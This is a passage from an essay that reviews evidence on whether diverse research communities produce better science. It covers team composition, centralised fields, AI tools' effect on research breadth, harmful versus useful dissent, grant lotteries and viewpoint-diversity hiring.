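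Novelty also did less for the careers of students whose sex was less common in their discipline. Among students with a typical number of new links, this group was 3.5 percent less likely than others to become research faculty. Among students with far more new links than usual, the gap was 9.5 percent.

The differences in novelty may be small. With about 800,000 theses in the analysis, an average gap of roughly 0.1 links would pass the strictest significance test Hofstra and colleagues used. The groups may also have studied different subjects. *Intersectional inequalities in science*, based on millions of papers, reports that American scientists' race and gender are strongly related to their research topics. A student who picks a topic that few theses have covered will produce many new pairs of terms without being especially original. This hardly weakens the case for admitting her, though,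 since the community also lacked research on neglected topics.

A more serious limitation is that counting new links doesn't measure whether the ideas are good. Each thesis also has only one author, so these results concern who brings new combinations into a field and don't show whether people do better work in mixed groups.

### Mixed teams

According to *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Yang and colleagues found that mixed-sex teams in medicine produced more novel and more influential ideas than same-sex teams. Campbell, Mehtani and colleagues (2013), in *Gender-Heterogeneous Working Groups Produce Higher Quality Science*, found a similar pattern among working groups at an American ecology centre, where papers by mixed-sex teams received 34 percent more citations than those by same-sex teams.

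Team size can distort such comparisons. If a quarter of researchers are women and teams form at random, 38 percent of two-person teams and 82 percent of six-person teams will be mixed. If large teams get more citations for other reasons, mixed teams will look better even if mixing has no effect. *Patterns of diversity in biomedical coauthorships* warns that studies without proper controls can inflate the benefits of diversity. It still found that papers by teams with more variety in gender and expertise mostly had more impact, although variety in expertise mattered less in teams of six or more.

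The effects of members' individual ability can also be mistaken for effects of a team's diversity. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* mentions research in which teams' gender composition seemed to affect their performance until the researchers adjusted for each member's ability.

Research on groups outside science doesn't settle the question. *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking* reports that many experiments, literature reviews and meta-analyses (which combine earlier studies' results) have found no consistent effect of gender diversity on creativity. Some studies found mixed groups more creative, some found them less creative, and some found no difference.

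A common explanation is that the effect of diversity depends on circumstances. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* lists several that researchers have proposed, including whether members welcome diversity, whether they treat each other as equals, and whether differences in one trait coincide with differences in another. For example, a group will probably have more trouble if all its women are also its newest members. This explanation is plausible, but a theory with enough such conditions can explain any result, so it needs testing on new data.

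Mixing nationalities in a research team may make its work less novel. According to *Disentangling the collaboration premium*, a growing body of evidence suggests that international teams receive many citations but tend to produce more conventional work. One proposed reason is that these teams find it harder to communicate and therefore choose safer projects. Citations could therefore be a misleading measure of how novel a team's ideas are.

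Mixed teams can also be less pleasant to work in. Specht and Crowston (2022), in *Interdisciplinary collaboration from diverse science teams can produce significant outcomes*, studied 22 scientific working groups. The more diverse groups produced more papers and citations, apparently because they drew on and published in a wider range of journals. But these same factors were associated with members being less satisfied and considering their group less effective. With only 22 groups, the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

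### Teams from separate networks

Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation*, looked at whether team members had worked together before. They used the previous five years of papers to divide each team into separate groups of past co-authors, and calculated:

structural diversity = number of separate groups / number of team members

Six people who have all written papers together score 1/6, or 0.17. Two trios that have never worked with each other score 0.33, and six strangers score 1.

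Peng and colleagues compared this score with a measure of how disruptive each paper was. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it was based on, as if it had replaced that work. Across 260 million papers from 1900 to 2025, a team one standard deviation higher in structural diversity wrote papers that were, on average, 0.025 standard deviations more disruptive. This effect is tiny. If both measures follow a bell curve, a team in the upper half for structural diversity has about a 51 percent chance of writing a paper in the upper half for disruption, compared with 50 percent if there were no relationship. The relationship looks much stronger in the study's graphs because they plot averages of large batches of papers, which hide most of the variation.

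Peng and colleagues also matched computer science papers from the most and least diverse quarters on features such as team size and the senior author's experience. The gap between the two quarters was larger, at 0.12 standard deviations. They then examined papers funded by the US National Science Foundation before and after 2012, when it made more projects involving several institutions eligible for money. The average number of separate groups in a team rose from 2.10 to 2.28, and the papers became more disruptive. Peng and colleagues rightly don't treat this as proof, since there was no comparison group and anything else that changed at about the same time could have made the papers more disruptive.

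The measure of diversity is also crude, because six strangers who trained in the same tradition get the highest possible score even if they agree about everything. A paper with few references can score as disruptive without containing a new idea, because later authors have less to cite alongside it. The main analysis did not adjust for the number of references.

Peng and colleagues suggest that structurally diverse teams, though more original, communicate more slowly and have more trouble agreeing. They did not measure either problem. Specht and Crowston's dissatisfied working groups are better evidence of such problems, although those groups were diverse in a different way.

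### Centralised fields and leading scientists

A field can be uniform because a few people write most of its papers. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, examined 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a human gene. Robots had tested the same drugs and genes in a separate project, so the researchers could check the claims against results that no journal had selected. A claim counted as replicated if the robots' result went in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

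Where the robots' results were consistent across different conditions, claims from a single paper replicated about 60 percent of the time. Claims with the most support, from about seven papers on average, replicated considerably more often. Centralisation also mattered. Among 2,493 claims supported by several papers, the odds of replication were only 0.36 times as high in the most centralised communities as in the least centralised. For example, if a claim from the least centralised community had a 75 percent chance of replicating, a claim from the most centralised would have a 52 percent chance.

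Claims also replicated more often when the supporting papers used different methods or cited different earlier work. But centralisation and the amount of support accounted for most of this difference, because groups that shared authors also tended to use the same methods and cite the same earlier work.

Pairs of papers on the same claim contradicted each other about 11 percent of the time if they had no authors in common, but only about 1 percent of the time if they shared an author. Agreement between papers with shared authors is therefore weak evidence for the claim. The difference also suggests that researchers sometimes don't publish results that conflict with their earlier papers.

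Varied communities might form around claims that were already reliable. Outside laboratories may prefer to study effects that look strong, and strong effects are easier to replicate. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied in the robots' experiments, but scientists may have had other clues about which claims were worth pursuing.

The finding fits Zollman's simulations, in which sparse networks protected people from misleading early results. But Danchev and colleagues measured shared authorship, and laboratories with no authors in common may still read everything each other publishes.

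A close group may also discourage outsiders from entering a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happened in the life sciences when leading researchers died early. After a death, the researcher's former collaborators published less in the field. People who had never worked with the researcher published more, and their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

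This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of existing teams, because a field that is running out of ideas does not cause its leader to die. The reason outsiders enter is less certain. They may have had rival ideas that they were reluctant to publish while the leader was alive, or the collaborators' departure may simply have left more room for newcomers. The increase in outsiders' papers also does not show that the field was better off, since it had lost the leader's future work.

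### Religion and politics

These studies measured differences such as sex, race, nationality, expertise and past collaboration. None measured researchers' religion, politics or any other part of their worldview, for which those differences are poor substitutes. For example, Black graduate students in science are on average more religious than white ones, so some of the nonwhite students in Hofstra's study may have drawn on religious beliefs that their classmates lacked. But the study cannot show whether those beliefs influenced their new links.

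The immigration experiment comes closer, because Borjas and Breznau knew each team's politics, but they asked whether politics affected the teams' answers, not whether politically mixed communities do better research. Sulik and colleagues linked psychologists' survey answers to their publications, and researchers could use a similar method to study religious diversity. They could compare how novel research on prayer or family life is, and how well it replicates, across departments with different mixes of religious belief.

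Without a direct comparison of this kind, the evidence on teams and fields supports worldview diversity only by analogy. The analogy with centralised fields is particularly weak because two departments of atheists with no shared authors, methods or reading would count as fully independent in Danchev's study, even if every member made the same assumption about religion. The study therefore supports funding several separate laboratories more strongly than it supports hiring people with different worldviews.

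### Artificial intelligence and the range of research

Scientists who consult the same few AI systems might become more alike, even if their own beliefs differ. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for signs of AI use in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not, but their papers covered a narrower range of topics.

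Hao and colleagues measured this range by using a language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects are close together. Batches of AI papers spread over a 4.63 percent smaller distance than batches of other papers. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite each other, which suggests many people were working on the same popular problem without building on one another's results.

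The 4.63 percent figure comes from Hao and colleagues' comparison of AI papers with other papers, not of science before and after AI. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, so the figure does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Papers that share any one method may cover a narrower range than papers in general. AI papers might also appear close together partly because their abstracts use the same technical terms. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and their results for recent systems such as large language models are preliminary.

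They did find that the concentration likely arises because scientists use AI most where data are plentiful. AI may have the opposite effect when it supplies data that a field lacks. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. In 2021 it gave researchers hundreds of thousands of predicted structures almost overnight. Basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown then rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins with known structures. Hill and Stein found no similar change in early drug development.

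AI systems can also propose theories, and these resemble each other more than human theories do. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 73 scientists and doctoral students and 25 language models to predict which features of an academic paper, such as its field or the share of women among its authors, are associated with a discussion of racial or gender inequality. Some tasks concerned single features and others combinations of two. A score of 1 was perfect and 0 was no better than chance.

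| Task | Average person | Average AI model | People's pooled predictions | AI models' pooled predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Gender, single features | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Race, combinations | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Gender, combinations | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The average AI model did as well as the average person or better. But on the race task with single features, pooling raised the people's score by 0.17 and the AI models' by only 0.06. The people made more varied mistakes, which partly cancelled out, and their advantage remained when Li and colleagues compared groups of equal size. The people's written explanations differed from one another about twice as much as the models'. After seeing the correct results, the AI models revised their explanations more than the people did, but the new explanations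 were just as similar as the old ones.

This is only one case, and an unusual explanation may also be a bad one. On the race task with combinations, the AI models had the higher pooled score, though the difference could be due to chance. People and AI models also made some of the same mistakes. For example, everyone who expected the combination of female authors and a social science journal to help predict papers on gender inequality thought the two would reinforce each other, but the data showed the reverse. Adding AI models to a group of scientists does little to expose an assumption that both already share.

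However, AI can give different teams different advice. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated research teams making a series of decisions, such as which animal to test a drug on, where the best choice often depended on the team's other choices. An AI system that gave every team the same advice helped only if the decisions it covered were fairly independent of the rest and teams used it in moderation. Otherwise, the teams settled too early on similar strategies. When the system accounted for each team's other decisions, its advice kept their strategies more varied and helped with a wider range of problems.

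Others want AI that deliberately departs from human habits. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, about the work of Hao and colleagues, argues that scientists' incentives push them to improve what they already know, and calls for AI systems "tuned to surprise" that can make new kinds of observation. Such a system has no career to protect, so it could in principle pursue a hypothesis that every scientist in a field considers hopeless.

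Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes, was an early example of a machine that pursues rival hypotheses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how Adam assigned probabilities to competing hypotheses, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised the probabilities. Adam made new discoveries this way, but its reasoning started from existing biological knowledge, and a machine that takes its background beliefs from a community may also take on that community's blind spots.

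## Which dissent helps and how to get it

A department that hires someone with unusual beliefs has to answer her bad objections as well as her good ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an objection takes a week to answer and that one in 50 is right. The department then spends about a year of one person's time on each correct objection, which may be worthwhile. But once someone has shown that an objection is wrong, answering it again takes just as long and teaches nobody anything. The fourth premise of the argument against uniform communities is that adding people with other beliefs is worth drawbacks such as this lost time.

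### The hockey stick

*Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner 2015) describes how serious such harms can be. In 1998 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published a graph of six centuries of northern hemisphere temperatures, which they soon extended to a thousand years. It became known as the hockey stick because it rises steeply at the end. In 2003 Stephen McIntyre, who had worked in mining, and the economist Ross McKitrick argued that the data were bad, but they had used an incorrect version. In 2005 they argued that the graph's shape came from the way Mann's team had centred its tree-ring measurements. Other researchers replied that McIntyre and McKitrick had discarded the warming pattern as noise.

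That summer Joe Barton, a congressman who supported the fossil fuel industry, wrote to all three scientists. He told Mann to hand over lists of his funding, computer code and a detailed history of his research. Barton had no authority to compel this, but Mann felt he had to respond and hired lawyers. Two official reports and a congressional hearing followed. Other prominent climate scientists faced similar attacks, and some received death threats. Biddle and Leuschner know of no evidence that the dissenting researchers were directly responsible for these.

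Intimidation may also have made other scientists more cautious. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change repeatedly underestimated carbon dioxide emissions and sea level rise, and a few scientists admitted that they avoided strong claims for fear of attack. This evidence is only suggestive, because scientists' usual reluctance to raise a false alarm could also explain the underestimates.

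The third harm was public doubt. *The Wall Street Journal* presented McIntyre as a fearless outsider, and a senator cited the 2003 paper when he opposed a bill to limit emissions.

The case is less one-sided than Biddle and Leuschner suggest. A National Academy of Sciences panel supported the graph's main finding, with high confidence for the last 400 years and less for earlier centuries. But it agreed with the critics that the team's method of centring the data could distort such a graph, and advised against using it, though the method had made little difference here. The worst harm came from how politicians and anonymous callers used the dispute. McIntyre did not work at a university, so no university hiring policy would have kept him out of the dispute.

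### Telling harmful dissent from useful dissent

Biddle and Leuschner think that dissent from a hypothesis impedes knowledge if it meets four conditions.

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
3. It protects producers from the risk of a false alarm by exposing the public to more danger.
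4. The two risks fall mostly on different people.

Some industry-funded studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, illustrate the second and third conditions. Bisphenol A may be harmful because it resembles oestrogen, but these studies tested it on a strain of rat that hardly reacts to oestrogen. None of the industry-funded studies of low doses found harm, while 90 percent of the government-funded ones did. The first condition explains why bad arguments against relativity do so little damage. Nobody loses money if relativity is correct, so politicians don't write to physicists to dispute it.

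Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object that these conditions miss obvious cases. Miller explains in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, are working against the drug companies' interests. Biddle and Leuschner never said that all harmful dissent meets their conditions, but a test that misses these cases is not very useful. De Melo-Martín and Intemann add that the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard, because they differ on what counts as signal rather than noise.

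Simpler tests also fail. In *The Fight against Doubt*, a review of de Melo-Martín and Intemann's book, Furman writes that if journals excluded everyone with a financial interest, they would lose Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccines who has invested in the vaccine industry.

Miller proposes that dissent is inappropriate if it arose through a politically illegitimate process, if it distributes risks unfairly, or if it uses standards of evidence that no reasonable researcher could work with. One example is a study of genetically modified corn. Nearly all the ladybirds that ate it had died by the eighth day, so in the next experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. Miller's last condition fits this case well. The fairness condition is harder to apply. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS think that HIV drugs cause it, so to them treatment is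 the unfair risk. Miller would trust whichever side is more likely to have knowledge. That seems right, but it means settling much of the scientific dispute before deciding whether the dissent is harmful.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* that targeting dissent is misguided and dangerous, and that it would be better to build trust in scientists. As president of South Africa, Thabo Mbeki suspected mainstream AIDS researchers of racism and turned to people who denied that HIV was the cause. Furman puts the avoidable deaths at 330,000. If Mbeki had trusted the mainstream researchers, the dissenters would hardly have mattered. But trust takes a long time to build, and Nash argues in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science* that leaving dissent alone can be dangerous too. In *Is it appropriate to ‘target’ inappropriate dissent?*, Leuschner defends a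 mild form of targeting, exposing manufactured dissent. This lets readers find out who paid for a study and which rats it used, without taking away anyone's right to publish.

None of this helps much with creationists. A paper claiming that granite cooled within a year breaks the standards of geology, but no industry profits from it and believing it would harm few people.

### Longino's four norms

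Helen Longino's *How Values Can Be Good for Science* sets out four norms for how a community should treat its critics, whoever they are. The community needs venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its members must respond to criticism, changing their views where necessary. They need public standards that critics can appeal to. And they should treat each other as intellectual equals, though Longino calls this equality "tempered" because expertise still counts.

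Here is how the norms apply to a geologist who has signed a young-Earth creed and to a religious cosmologist who accepts the standard evidence.

| Norm | Creationist geologist | Religious cosmologist |
|---|---|---|
| Venues | Can submit papers like anyone else | Can submit papers like anyone else |
| Response to criticism | Cannot change her mind about the Earth's age | Can change her mind about any result |
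| Shared standards | Puts Scripture above measurements | Uses the same standards as her colleagues |
| Equality | Deserves a hearing on fossils, but has little claim to one on the Earth's age | Deserves the same hearing as an atheist |

Under these norms, the cosmologist's colleagues clearly have no reason to discount her ordinary work because she is religious, just as Hoyle had no good reason to distrust the big bang because a priest had proposed it. The geologist's case is also fairly clear. Her colleagues should explain once why they think the Earth is old, but they don't have to keep explaining it to someone who has promised not to be persuaded.

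A creationist who has signed nothing is a harder case. The RATE group responded to criticism by accepting that rocks contain a great deal of radioactive decay, but it then proposed that decay had once been much faster. Its members could call this a response, though most geologists would call it an evasion. As Miller notes, de Melo-Martín and Intemann ask who should judge whether dissenters have responded, and when a community may move on. Longino's norms don't answer either question, but they do protect a creationist who finds ooids in the Coconino Sandstone and argues from the grains alone, since her colleagues can check everything she says.

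The cosmologist is a hard case if she proposes that God caused the big bang, because this breaks methodological naturalism, the rule that science should appeal only to natural causes. Longino thinks a community's standards are themselves open to criticism, so the cosmologist's colleagues should listen to her argument against the rule. If she shows only that they can't prove it, Longino says they should become less confident in it. They need to give up such an assumption only if it conflicts with their data, aims or other commitments.

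Longino adds that under these norms an assumption everyone shares may gain credibility by surviving criticism that never addressed it. Her solution is to seek criticism from other communities, but they may be hard to reach, and some will have nothing useful to say. Kitcher (2002), in *The Third Way*, agrees that a community should include all the relevant points of view but admits it is hard to say which are relevant. His example is the women who entered primatology in the 1970s and noticed that low-ranking males could father many offspring by befriending females. The relevance of women's perspectives is clear in hindsight, but a department has to decide which perspectives to include before it knows what the newcomers will notice.

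In *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, Hicks points out a more disturbing problem with Longino's account, which seems to require communities to cultivate racist and sexist scientists. The usual reply is that such people don't respond to criticism. Hicks thinks this misses what is wrong with them, and that their moral views are reason enough to marginalise them. Hicks may be right, but this argument doesn't apply to the creationist geologist, whose mistake is about geology rather than morality.

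### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Instead of recruiting someone who disagrees, a department could ask one of its own members to argue the other side. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested Mill's view that this is a poor substitute for hearing from a believer. Small groups discussed how much compensation an injured person should get, and one member either sincerely disagreed or played devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more good ideas than those with a devil's advocate, even when the others knew that the devil's advocate believed what she had to argue. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

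Perhaps people take an objection less seriously when they know that someone had to make it. But these were short discussions of a legal case, and the number of ideas people produce in an hour is weak evidence of what happens in a laboratory over five years. An assigned critic can still be better than none. In a 1990 review of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's plan than when they received only the plan.

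Nemeth's results support having somebody who really disagrees, but she need not have a different worldview.

### Collaboration between opponents

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and say beforehand which results would count against each side. The best-known recent example concerns two theories of consciousness. Supporters of integrated information theory tie consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and locate it mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory think we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the frontal areas play a large part in this.

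The two camps agreed on what each theory implied the experiments would show, and laboratories that favoured neither theory ran them on 256 people. They published the results in *Nature* in 2025. The first camp had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the researchers did not find this. The second camp had predicted a burst of frontal activity when the image disappeared, and that was mostly missing too. The results gave more support to some of each camp's other predictions, and leading supporters of both theories continued to hold their views.

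None of the participants changed their minds, but everyone else now has results that neither side can easily dismiss as the work of its opponents. The method is less useful in a uniform community, because it needs a rival theory that already has supporters and so cannot help a hypothesis that nobody defends. It also needs opponents who can name a result that would count against their view. A creationist bound by a creed could not do this for the age of the Earth, though she might for the origin of a particular layer of sandstone.

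Committees can make disagreement visible more easily by publishing minority reports, as *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* recommends. Minority reports alongside the 1956 report on radiation would have shown readers how much the geneticists who wrote it disagreed about safe doses.

### Lotteries and other ways to spread research

Funders can also pay for research that most reviewers think will fail. Suppose a foundation has 100 proposals and money for 20. If it funds the 20 that reviewers rank highest, a researcher whose proposal ranks 45th every year never gets a grant. If it instead funds the top 10, rejects the bottom 40 and picks 10 of the other 50 at random, she has a 20 percent chance of a grant each year and a 67 percent chance of at least one in five years.

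This lottery would help a proposal that reviewers find mediocre, but not the gout drug trial if they ranked it among the worst 40. The foundation could give even the worst 40 a small chance, but if the reviewers were right, it would then pay for many useless trials. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for some of its grants since 2013, and 63 percent of applicants who answered a survey found this acceptable. This suggests that researchers will tolerate a lottery, but it doesn't show whether the winners do more original work.

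The philosophers Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor compared lotteries with other ways of keeping transient diversity, drawing mainly on simulations like Zollman's. They point out that scientists who all hold the same beliefs can still spread their work over rival hypotheses if they agree that a few laboratories will always test the less promising ones. Funders can arrange this, and should perhaps pay those laboratories extra, because their researchers are less likely to make a famous discovery.

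Wu and O'Connor also want companies to share their research, and universities to bring in people from more varied backgrounds and pay more attention to researchers whom colleagues tend to ignore. They advise against encouraging scientists to be stubborn or biased, since this can split a community permanently. They also generally advise against restricting communication, though doing so temporarily can be useful. For example, the four Event Horizon Telescope teams that imaged a black hole worked separately until each had its own image, so no team could copy another's mistake.

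The idea that funders can replace differences of belief doesn't hold in medicine. Research ethics allows a doctor to enrol patients in a trial only if she is genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, so a funder can't tell her to test a drug she expects to do worse. Wu and O'Connor suggest funding doctors who disagree, so that each can test the treatment she prefers. If every doctor thinks the new drug is worse, there may be no ethical way to test it on patients.

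Their recommendations are only as reliable as the models, in which scientists usually choose among options they already know. A lottery can fund an unpopular proposal only if someone has written one.

### Recruiting people for their views

In April 2025 the US government demanded that Harvard commission an audit of the viewpoint diversity of its students, staff and leaders, and hire new faculty for their views in any department that was not "individually viewpoint diverse". Harvard refused, and the government froze more than $2 billion of its research funding. In September a federal judge ruled the freeze unlawful, in lawsuits brought by Harvard and by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). In October the government offered nine universities better access to federal money if they committed, among other things, to a broad range of viewpoints in every department. Most declined.

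The case for more viewpoint diversity is much older than these demands. Heterodox Academy, whose founders include a co-author of the 2015 paper on politics in social psychology, argues that scholars who share a political outlook ask the same questions and let weak claims pass when they like the conclusion. It mainly wants academics to change universities from within. Minding the Campus' *Lisa Siraganian Gets Viewpoint Diversity Backward* (2025) appeals to Mill and argues that a faculty in which 90 percent share a political orientation is not intellectually free. RealClearWire's *Seven Faulty Theses Against Viewpoint Diversity* (2025) says that some prominent conservatives who want more viewpoint diversity objected to the government's demands on free-speech grounds.

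Both articles attack *Seven Theses Against Viewpoint Diversity*, an essay that the literary scholar Lisa Siraganian wrote for the AAUP's magazine. She notes that the government never defined viewpoint diversity, and she considers the idea incoherent. According to Public Discourse (2026), critics of viewpoint diversity suspect a political motive and fear that outsiders will override scholarly standards and the independence of departments. A supporter's blog post about the essay (2025) adds that discredited ideas such as scientific racism could return in the name of balance. The essay is not official AAUP policy, and Public Discourse (2025) criticises Siraganian for not defining viewpoint diversity either.

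Siraganian is right that nobody could represent every viewpoint in every department. But a department can notice that a viewpoint is missing without having a complete list, just as a geologist can see that her colleagues have ignored a hypothesis without having a list of every possible one. Siraganian's opponents are right that shared politics can hide a bad assumption, as it seems to have done in the questionnaire that counted optimism about natural resources as denial. That is a good reason to want some conservatives in social psychology, but it gives little reason to count conservatives in a chemistry department.

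The government's plan also applied the test at the wrong level, to individual departments instead of the whole field. Suppose that a tenth of qualified applicants hold some view and that departments ignore it when hiring. By chance alone, about 35 percent of ten-person departments will have nobody who holds it, and an auditor would find each of those deficient. But if the field has 50 ten-person departments, about 50 people in it will hold the view, which is enough to criticise the others' papers.

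Hiring people for their views can also make it harder for them to change their minds. If a department hires someone as its conservative and she becomes a liberal, the department fails its next audit. She therefore has a reason to keep quiet about her doubts, much as she would if she had signed a creed. Applicants also have a reason to claim whatever views the department lacks.

American universities have even less freedom to recruit for religious belief. Federal law forbids most employers to choose staff by religion, though religious colleges are exempt. A secular sociology department therefore can't advertise for a Christian, but it can advertise for someone who studies small churches. Some applicants will probably belong to one, and the department can choose among all the applicants by the quality of their work.
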